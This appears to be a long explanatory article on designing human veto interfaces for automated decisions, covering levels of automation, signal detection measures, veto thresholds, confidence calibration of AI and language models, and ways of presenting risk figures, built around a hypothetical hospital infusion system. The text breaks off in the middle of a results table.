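# Human veto interfaces for AI decisions: how to show risk and uncertainty to operators

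## What a veto is and what the operator has to judge

Some automated systems carry out their decisions unless a person stops them in time. Stopping such an action is called a veto. A veto interface has a display that shows what the system is about to do and a control that lets an operator prevent it. Air-defence crews used such interfaces long before anyone applied them to modern AI, and much of the evidence about them comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

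In an imaginary hospital, software adjusts the rates of patients' drug infusions. It reads the bedside monitors and the latest laboratory results, calculates a new rate and shows the change on a pharmacist's screen. Thirty seconds later the pump switches to the new rate, unless the pharmacist has pressed a button to keep the old one. Those thirty seconds are the veto window. She cannot recalculate every dose in that time, so her decision to stop a change depends heavily on what the screen shows her about the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do.

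### Veto and approval

The usual way to place such a system is a scale of ten levels that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their subject was supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, use that term for work in which people set up, monitor and now and then adjust a computer that itself runs the process. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a shortened version of the scale, which in plain words runs:

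1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether to inform the person.
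10. It acts alone, and the person has no part.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If a pharmacist says nothing about a proposed dose change, the old dose continues under approval (level 5), but the new dose takes effect under a veto (level 6). If a colleague calls her away for a minute, a patient may miss a change he needed under approval, or get a change that nobody checked under a veto. A hospital whose software is nearly always right, and whose patients suffer from delay, has some reason to prefer the veto. The resulting errors can be serious, though. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an experiment in which operators supervised four simulated drones. The most automated mode did best on several measures but also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake.

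When an operator doesn't veto a decision, it is also hard to tell afterwards why. The hospital's log will have the same blank entry whether the pharmacist checked the change and agreed with it or was on the phone and missed it.

A short deadline alone does not give an operator a veto. Inagaki's example is the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which calls out an instruction such as "climb". Pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but the system cannot move the aircraft, so the aircraft stays on its old path if they do nothing. Inagaki therefore puts the system at level 4.

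Other authors make nearly the same distinction in different terms. In the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a system with a "human in the loop" cannot complete any task without a person's confirmation, while one with a "human on the loop" can normally finish its tasks alone. "Human on the loop" is broader than "veto", because a person may be able to interrupt a system that neither announces its actions nor waits for an objection. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), which describes the operator's side, people comply or refuse to comply with a decision that automation proposes, but rely or decline to rely on an action it is already taking.

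The American Patriot missile system can operate with either human approval or a human veto. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats for a person to engage, and in automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its set criteria unless a person halts it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training. Requiring approval would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that war's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person had confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified target.

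They attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking. Cummings cites a 1999 laboratory experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants watched gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed wrong directives from a simulated aid, although they could have checked contrary evidence. This figure counts the people who erred and gives limited information about how often each one did. A biased operator who has to approve decisions does so too readily, but one who only has a veto can let a decision through by doing nothing, which looks the same as agreeing with it.

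The ten levels have drawn much criticism. Sheridan later explained, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and that he and Verplank never meant it as guidance for designers. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation a loss of human control. He proposes rating the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. His objection applies well to vetoes, since level 6 includes both a thirty-second window with a clear display and a two-second window with a cryptic one. Researchers still use the scale to classify systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that helps people explore data, found only five of the ten levels in use and little work on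 the higher ones.

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) criticizes the list for leaving open how the person should decide whether to step in, which is the most damaging complaint for a veto display.

### Confidence, risk and uncertainty

Part of the answer depends on what the screen shows, and three quantities are easy to run together. Confidence is the system's own estimate of the probability that its output is correct. A dose change with 95% confidence has, by the software's reckoning, a 5% chance of being wrong. That reckoning is only as good as the system's calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so that outputs given 90% are right nine times in ten. (Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use "calibration" for something else, the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do.)

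Risk combines the probability that an action is wrong with the harm it would do if it were. Suppose the software announces two changes, each with 95% confidence. One cuts a stable adult's maintenance fluid from 100 to 80 millilitres an hour. If that is wrong, the patient becomes slightly dehydrated until the next check. The other doubles the morphine rate of a frail patient just out of surgery, who may stop breathing if the change is wrong. Both changes have a 5% chance of being wrong. If we score the harm, very crudely, at 1 for the fluid and 200 for the morphine, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the fluid and 0.05 × 200 = 10 for the morphine.

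The scores are invented, but the order would stay the same with most sensible replacements. Even at 99% confidence, the morphine change would have an expected harm of 2, forty times that of the fluid change. But a screen that ranked changes by confidence alone would direct the pharmacist to the fluid change first.

A veto can also do harm, because it leaves the old dose running and the old dose may be the dangerous one. How much risk justifies a veto therefore depends on how much harm would come from wrongly blocking the new dose and how much from wrongly allowing it.

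Uncertainty is what the system cannot predict about the outcome. Some of it, called aleatory uncertainty, comes from chance. Patients of the same age, weight and kidney function respond differently to the same dose, and no further test beforehand would reveal exactly how a particular patient will respond. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from missing knowledge. For example, the software may have no kidney result since yesterday, or its developers may have trained it on adults when the patient is a child.

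Missing knowledge or ordinary variation between patients could bring the software's confidence down to 80%, and the number alone would not show which, even though the pharmacist's options depend on it. If the kidney result is missing, she may have seen it herself, or she can veto the change and call the laboratory. If the doubt comes from ordinary variation between patients, she will learn very little by waiting and has to weigh the harms as they stand. Missing knowledge may also not lower the confidence. For example, software built without any data from children can still report 95% confidence in a child's dose.

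### Counting right and wrong vetoes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention, and treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. Psychologists developed signal detection theory for judgements of this kind, and it can also be used to score them. Suppose that in one month the software announces 1,000 dose changes, 50 of them wrong, and the pharmacist responds as follows (the counts are made up).

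| | Vetoed | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Her catch rate, the share of wrong changes she stops, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Her false veto rate, the share of right changes she stops, is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Even though that rate is low, 95 of her 135 vetoes, about seven in ten, stopped a change that should have gone ahead, because right changes are much more common than wrong ones.

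Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how an operator uses a veto. The pharmacist made the right call in 895 of 1,000 cases, but a colleague who never vetoed anything would have been right in 950. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI advice, which often reports accuracy and agreement with the AI. Those measures do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide.

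Signal detection theory separates that shift from real skill. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an operator tells right actions from wrong ones, whatever her general readiness to veto. Response bias, written c, measures her general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the case in front of her. With C for the catch rate and F for the false veto rate,

$$d' = z(C) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(C) + z(F)\,]$$

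where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The pharmacist's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Her c is 0.22, and the positive sign means that she leans towards letting changes through.

A colleague catches 45 of the 50 wrong changes but also vetoes 190 of the 950 right ones. That is a catch rate of 90% and a false veto rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of 2.12, the same as the pharmacist's, and a c of −0.22. The two tell right changes from wrong ones equally well, but the colleague is more willing to veto. If a new display moved the pharmacist to the colleague's figures, its makers could truthfully claim that it raised her catch rate by ten percentage points, even though it had not helped her tell right changes from wrong ones.

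Automation bias can show up in either measure. An operator who looks at the evidence but accepts the machine's decisions when in doubt will have a high c. One who has stopped looking loses sensitivity. If she vetoes one change in ten at random, she stops 10% of the wrong changes and 10% of the right ones, so her d′ is zero.

These figures must be based on a fair number of wrong actions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, uses the same formulas and notes that an observed rate of 0 or 100% makes z infinite. To avoid this, it adds one half to the count and one to the total, so five catches out of five become 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

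Many papers use the opposite convention, in which the signal is correct advice, accepting correct advice is a "hit", and rejecting wrong advice is a "correct rejection". Their correct-rejection rate is the catch rate, and their hit rate is 100% minus the false veto rate. A "false alarm" in these papers is accepting wrong advice, which is a missed veto. Under this convention, the pharmacist in the table would have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Her d′ would still be 2.12, but her c would change sign. A reader who mistook the 90% for her catch rate would think she stops nine wrong changes in ten, when she stops eight.

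### Five steps in thirty seconds

To cast a veto, the pharmacist has to notice the announcement, read it, compare it with other evidence, decide, and act, all within the thirty-second window. If she is busy with another patient's chart and looks up after twelve seconds, she has eighteen left for the remaining steps. Acting is the shortest step, but it still fails if she presses the button in the thirty-first second, because the pump has already changed.

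Operators can misread a display even when the system is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military one that was descending. Cummings puts much of the blame on the display, which did not show how fast the altitude was changing. The crew had to compare readings from different moments and do the subtraction themselves, in combat. Although the crew did not hold a veto, a pharmacist who does must do the same kind of subtraction if the screen shows the new infusion rate without the old one.

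Comparison is the step where she can add information the software lacks, such as a nurse's remark or a result not yet in the record. It is also probably the easiest step to skip, because she can read an announcement and decide on it without opening the chart.

Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the disturbance is not handling it well. A patient's falling blood pressure is an anomaly. The software has presumably registered it, and the dose change on the screen may be the proper response, so the pharmacist should not veto the change just because the patient looks unwell. She has to judge whether the change will help this patient or make the problem worse.

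Waiting for more evidence improves that judgement but leaves less time to act on it. Dekker and Woods took air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes. They found that controllers would struggle to justify intervening early and to carry out an intervention late. They also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors who could not tell whether intervening would help often let the trouble grow. In the hospital, the change goes ahead if the pharmacist is still unsure after thirty seconds.

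## When a veto is worth casting and how good the risk estimate must be

An operator can calculate how much risk justifies a veto from the harm that each kind of mistake would do.

### The veto threshold

Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, B the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and S the loss if the operator stops a right one. Stopping a wrong action and allowing a right one both count as zero loss, so in the hospital B is the extra harm from a wrong new dose compared with staying on the old one.

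Letting the action through has an expected loss of pB, and stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − p)S. The veto is the better choice when

$$pB > (1-p)S, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{S}{S+B}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to S. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. If a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a needless stop (B = 19, S = 1), it is 1/20, or 5%. The pharmacist should then stop a change labeled "90% confident". The change has a 10% probability of being wrong, so the expected harm is 1.9 if she lets it through and 0.9 if she stops it. Stopping such changes does less harm on average, even though nine out of ten of these vetoes will block a good change.

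The fluid and morphine changes described earlier both had 95% confidence, or a 5% chance of error, with harms of 1 and 200 if wrong. If needlessly blocking either change does a harm of 1, the operator should veto the fluid change when its chance of error is above 50% and the morphine change when its chance of error is above about 0.5%. The operator should therefore allow the fluid change and veto the morphine change, which would need more than 99.5% confidence to go ahead.

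Somebody has to choose B and S, and there is no neutral way to do it. It may help to express the choice as a number of needless stops. A threshold of 5% means that the hospital will accept up to 19 needless stops to prevent one wrong dose, and doctors can probably argue about that more easily than about abstract losses.

### When checking is better

The pharmacist can also open the chart before she decides. Checking takes time, which has a cost k because other patients are waiting, and it is fallible. Let h be the catch rate and f the false veto rate among the changes she checks. The expected loss from checking is

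$$k + p(1-h)B + (1-p)fS,$$

where the middle term covers wrong changes that she misses and the last one covers right changes that she stops by mistake.

If k = 0.1, h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, with B and S as before, the expected loss from checking is 0.1 + 3.8p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.2 + 3.7p. This is less than 19p, the loss from letting the change through, when p is above 0.2/15.3, or about 1.3%. It is less than 1 − p, the loss from stopping the change, when p is below 0.8/4.7, or about 17%. She should check when p is between those values.

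Now suppose she is in a hurry, which lowers h to 0.5 and raises f to 0.2. (These figures are also invented, though experiments have measured the real effects of haste.) The expected loss from checking becomes 0.3 + 9.3p, and checking is the best option only when p is between about 3.1% and 6.8%.

| Probability that the change is wrong | Let through | Stop | Careful check | Hasty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
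| 1% | **0.19** | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 2% | 0.38 | 0.98 | **0.27** | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.39** | 0.77 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 0.90 | **0.57** | 1.23 |
| 30% | 5.70 | **0.70** | 1.31 | 3.09 |

The table gives the expected loss for each choice, with the lowest in bold. At a 10% risk, a pharmacist with enough time should open the chart. If she has time only for a hasty look, she should stop the change without checking. At a 2% risk, she should open the chart if she has time to check it properly, and otherwise let the change through.

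Checking helps most at the veto threshold itself, where the other two options cost the same. A little algebra shows that it is worth doing at some value of p only if

$$k < (h-f)\,\frac{SB}{S+B}.$$

With these losses the fraction is 0.95, so if a check takes time equivalent to a loss of 0.1, the share of wrong changes it catches must exceed the share of right changes it stops by at least 10.5 percentage points. A check that stops both equally often is never worth the time. The calculation also assumes that h is the same for every case. This assumption favors checking, because a wrong change that the software rates at 99% may well look right to a pharmacist too.

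A veto display therefore has to help the operator sort cases into three groups: let through, check and stop. The estimate most needs to be accurate when the risk is low. If the screen shows 1% and the true risk is 10%, she lets the change through at an expected loss of 1.90, compared with 0.57 for a careful check. If it shows 40% and the true risk is 60%, she should stop the change either way. Errors in low estimates are also hard to detect, because in a group of changes where 3% are wrong, a sample of 100 has about one chance in five of containing no more than one mistake.

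### Where the estimate comes from

A common source is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose the infusion software chooses whether to raise, hold or lower a dose, and scores these options 3, 1 and 0. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, note that researchers typically take the probability of the chosen class as the model's confidence.

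Those probabilities add up to 100% whatever the input, and the formula can't assign any of that total to the possibility that a case is unlike anything in the data. This is why software built on data from adults can give such high confidence for a child's dose.

Developers can correct a classifier's probabilities afterwards. In temperature scaling, they divide all the scores by a single number, chosen to make the probabilities fit past cases with known answers. Dividing by 2 would bring the 84% down to 63%. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead, and isotonic regression fits rising steps. Histogram binning, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also lists, replaces a score with the success rate of past cases that had similar scores. But a correction fitted to adults may be wrong for children.

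An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same job. If ten models assess a patient and four disagree with the rest, the software probably lacks information needed to settle the case. Disagreement should increase with unfamiliar patients, and it often does. But models trained on the same records can share the same gap and agree on a wrong answer, and researchers dispute how good the resulting estimates are. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) combined three kinds of model on census, credit and student records. They got better estimates from one of the three alone, a random forest, which is itself a large collection of decision trees. To get a range for each case, they made 100 slightly altered copies of it and recorded how much the forest's probability changed. They knew the right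 answers, so they could test the ranges against them, and they write that using the method without such a test would be "reckless and naive".

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single probability. Developers take, say, 99 past cases and record the probability the model gave to the right answer in each. They then find a cut-off that 90 of those probabilities meet. If the cut-off is 15%, the software lists every option with a probability of at least 15%, which may be "raise" alone for one patient and all three options for another. Over many cases, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer, provided that new patients resemble the past ones. If the ward starts to admit children, this guarantee no longer holds, and the screen may look the same as before. The 90% is also an average over all sets. Sets with only one option may be right more or less often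 than 90% of the time, even though they look certain, so the operator cannot use them to determine p.

Estimates are harder to get from a language model, which writes free text. The same answer can be worded in many ways, as Hu and colleagues point out, and training on human preferences distorts the probabilities of individual words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the available methods into three families. Developers can read off the probability the model gave each word it generated, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question many times and measure how well the answers agree. If 17 out of 20 answers recommend the same dose, the last method gives 85%, but it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

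Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is the easiest method and needs no access to the model's inner workings, so most tests of commercial models use it. The percentages tend to bunch together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three small models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. After they trained one of these models further with a reward for accurate confidence, its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but the average confidence a user would see was only 9.7% lower.

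The model may contain better information internally than the percentage it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activations encode a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the stated percentage depends on an almost unrelated pattern. Adjusting the activations so that the percentage followed the signal reduced calibration error considerably. A hospital that buys its model through an online service could not make this adjustment itself.

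### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual frequency. The usual version, expected calibration error, puts cases with similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

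The Brier score is the average of (q − y)² over individual cases, where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose the software displays ten dose changes at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is their average, 0.10. For the Brier score, each right change at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right change adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 4.9, and dividing by the 20 changes gives a score of 0.245.

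On average, only reporting the true probability gives the best Brier score, whereas calibration error depends on how the analyst draws the bins. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure for both reasons.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful score. Wang and colleagues observe that a model has zero calibration error if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Suppose a program called Flat labels each of the thousand dose changes from the first section "95%", and 50 of them are wrong. Flat is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help the pharmacist decide which changes to stop. With B = 19 and S = 1, she loses 950 whether she stops everything or lets everything through. She does best by checking all thousand changes carefully, for a loss of 385.

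A second program, Sorted, is also perfectly calibrated. It labels 800 changes "99%", of which 8 are wrong, and 200 changes "79%", of which 42 are wrong. With these labels, she can decide without opening any charts. She lets the 800 through, for a loss of 8 × 19 = 152, and stops the 200, for a loss of 158 from the right changes among them. Her total loss is 310.

The Brier scores, 0.048 for Flat and 0.041 for Sorted, barely reflect the difference. AUROC shows it better. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Flat scores 0.5, which is chance, and Sorted about 0.84.

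Some real systems are close to Flat. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which small language models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Recalibration would not help, because it changes the numbers without separating cases that had the same score. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues recalibrated a neural network that predicted rain. Its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, but it became only slightly better at telling wet days from dry ones. Its Brier score improved only from 0.153 to 0.142, and its accuracy stayed just under 80%.

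### How well language models state their confidence

Most tests from 2026 find that stated confidence exceeds accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and on easy ones the models were mostly underconfident. In the hardest version of a task that involved guessing a person's age at death, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of success was 9.6%.

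A nine-point error is too large for a veto with the losses used here. If the display shows 99% when the true figure is 90%, the pharmacist will let through changes that she should check.

Newer models still have this problem, and how closely a single model's confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the task. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to spot AI-generated portraits, its mean confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its stated confidence averaged 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%. On a harder test in the same paper, which required piecing together answers from a folder of financial documents, its accuracy was 82.9% when the folder held only the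 relevant documents and 78.9% when it also held other files. Sánchez reports that the stated confidence of models in this test was the same whether they were right or wrong, so a reader could not have used it to find the mistakes.

The most extreme gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version of the same model pick open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that survived an audit, its mean forecast was 61.7%, which implied about 54 resolutions, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The AUROC was still 0.714, and the model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70. Such forecasts are useless as values of p,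 but someone could still use them to decide where to look first.

When a system takes actions, its forecasts of its own success are closer to what a veto display should show. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, before acting, whether they would complete a command-line task. All of them were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. They lowered their forecasts on the harder of two sets of tasks, but by less than their success rate fell. The models based these forecasts only on the task description. A system that has announced an action has more information, so its estimate might be better.

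GPT-6 models are overconfident as well. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol whether texts contained false, unsupported or contradictory statements. Its calibration error was 0.157. It gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its judgements, and an operator who skipped those judgements would have missed 69% of its errors. Liu and colleagues also tested five cheaper models that return only a verdict and a probability. For these models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a calibration figure measured on a different task.

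A model's confidence does not always give even a rough ranking of which answers are likely to be correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing. Confidence rose with correctness only for Claude Fable 5, and weakly (a correlation of 0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship, and the other three models were more confident when they were wrong.

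Other results are better. The two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had Brier scores of 0.103 on 200 multiple-choice questions, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, which five of the 15 models failed to beat. In the portrait study, most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models a month later were close to calibrated or slightly underconfident. Models have improved on tasks like these, but both tests use short, self-contained questions, and a veto usually concerns an action whose success depends on facts outside the prompt.

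The evidence supports using confidence to choose what to check. Liu and colleagues had one of the cheaper models pass its least confident judgements to another model. This improved accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model on three of the five types of error. Accuracy improved little or not at all on logical contradictions and broken instructions, where confidence was a poorer guide to correctness. A hospital would have to compare stated confidence percentages with outcomes in its own records before using them to let actions through unchecked.

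### What miscalibrated confidence does to users

People tend to take a confidence score at face value. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each participant guessed, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

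Participants wrongly followed the overconfident AI at a rate of 41%, against 28% for the calibrated one. They wrongly rejected the underconfident AI at a rate of 83%, against 73% for the calibrated one. In veto terms, overconfidence lowers the catch rate and underconfidence raises the false veto rate. The AI's help improved accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was calibrated and by only about 7 when it was not. Little more than a quarter of the participants in either miscalibrated group noticed anything wrong.

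A warning did not solve this. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, but not by how much, and gave them feedback on every practice task. About three quarters now recognized the problem, and those with the overconfident AI followed it less often when it was wrong. But they also rejected more of its good advice, and their overall results did not improve significantly.

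Practice seems to work better than warnings, at least under ideal conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds in which they had to judge from its stated confidence whether an AI was right. With an overconfident AI, they went from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident one, they went from 62% to 88%. The authors describe each person's reading of the score with two numbers, b for baseline trust and w for sensitivity to confidence:

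$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here c is the stated confidence and v is the accuracy the person takes it to mean. At first, participants on average read a stated 50% as about 65%, which would make an operator too slow to veto. Feedback then shifted b and w after each round. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never learned to use it.

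These conditions made the task easier to learn than it would be in practice. The scores separated right from wrong so cleanly that a perfect observer could have reached 97%, far better than the scores of real language models would allow. Participants also found out immediately whether each judgement was correct, which the pharmacist usually wouldn't. If she stops a change, the patient stays on the old dose, and she may never learn what the new one would have done.

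Some researchers argue that a display should deliberately depart from calibrated numbers. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. Nizri and colleagues base their own proposal on prospect theory, which holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. They adjusted the displayed numbers to offset this distortion and tested the result on rain forecasts and loan decisions. Recalibration combined with this correction brought people's decisions closer to the predictions, but recalibration alone did not. Participants reported the same level of trust in every condition.

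Getting operators to follow a prediction more closely is a doubtful goal when their job is to catch its mistakes. The correction would also interfere with the threshold rule. Under the paper's formula, the screen would show a true risk of 10% as about 4.5%, so a pharmacist who had learned to stop anything above 5% would let it through.

Calibrated numbers are the safer choice for a veto, but their calibration can change while the system is in use. Operators' trust often lags well behind a change in a system's reliability, according to *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army Research Laboratory. If an update corrected the infusion software's overconfidence overnight, a pharmacist who had spent months learning to discount its scores would probably keep doing so, and would veto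 good changes as a result.

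## Showing risk as numbers

Suppose the hospital buys a second program, a detector that checks each announced dose change and flags the ones that look like mistakes. The infusion software has improved, and only 10 of its 1,000 changes this month are wrong. The detector flags 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 correct changes.

The detector's makers can truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate. But a pharmacist looking at a flagged change needs to know how often flagged changes are wrong, which is a different figure. There are 108 flags and 9 of them are real, so the chance is about 8%. This is the predictive value of a flag. Bayes' theorem gives the same result from the probabilities:

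$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.108} \approx 8.3\%$$

The two figures are so far apart because right changes outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Flagging even a tenth of the right changes produces eleven false flags for every correct one. The base rate, the share of all changes that are wrong, is 1% here. On a ward with a base rate of 5%, the same detector would flag 45 wrong changes and 95 right ones in every thousand changes. The predictive value would rise to 32%, while the detection rate would stay at 90%.

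With the harms assumed earlier, the pharmacist should check a change with an 8% risk of being wrong, but stop one with a 90% risk without checking it. If she mistook the detection rate for the risk, she would block 99 good changes to stop 9 bad ones.

### What each number leaves to the reader

The detector's makers could put several different numbers on the screen beside a flagged change.

| On the screen | Question | Work left for the pharmacist |
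|---|---|---|
| "8% risk of error" | How likely is this change to be wrong? | Compare it with her veto threshold |
| "9 of 108 flagged changes were wrong" | How often have changes like this been wrong? | Judge whether this change is like those, and turn the count into a share |
| "Likelihood ratio 9" | How much should the flag alter her opinion? | Supply the odds before the flag and multiply |
| "Score 2.2" | Is this change more suspicious than another? | Find out how often changes with that score were wrong |
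| "90% detection rate" | How many of the wrong changes get a flag? | Find the base rate and the share of right changes that get a flag, then apply Bayes' theorem |

The likelihood ratio is how often the detector flags wrong changes (90%) divided by how often it flags right ones (10%), which is 9. Before the flag, the odds are 10 wrong to 990 right. Multiplying the first number by 9 gives 90 to 990, or 1 to 11, which is the same 8%. This format lets the pharmacist start from her own odds. If a nurse's remark had already made her think the change had a one in five chance of being wrong (odds of 1 to 4), the flag would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, if the detector had not used the same information.

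Few clinicians know the format well enough for that. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies. In one of them, only 17% of health professionals could define a likelihood ratio, while 76% could define sensitivity, the medical name for the detection rate (not d′). Knowing the definition didn't mean people could use it. In the 13 studies that reported the figure, the share of participants who could work out the probability of disease after a test ranged from 0% to 61%.

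### Three descriptions of one detector

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested the effect of giving operators different figures about the same detector. They analysed data from 60 university students, who used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, to simulate keeping a swarm of drones level. At the same time, the students had to report whether a person appeared in any of four photographs from the drones. In each ten-second trial, they could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second.

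A detector called out "Danger" at the start of a trial if it recognized a threat, and otherwise stayed silent. The students could rely on it or check for themselves. They did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one, and each student saw one of three kinds of figure throughout. The first was overall success, the share of all the detector's responses that are right. The second was predictive values, the shares of alarms and of silences that are right. The third was the hit rate, the share of threats that set off an alarm, together with the correct rejection rate, the share of harmless trials that do not. Before starting, each student had to calculate their group's figures correctly in an example.

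In the results below, reliance means not checking the photographs when the detector gave no alarm, and compliance means reporting a threat based only on the detector's alarm. Each cell gives the result for the weaker detector first.

| Figures shown | Values | Reliance | Compliance | Trust (0–100) | Total score (of 15) |
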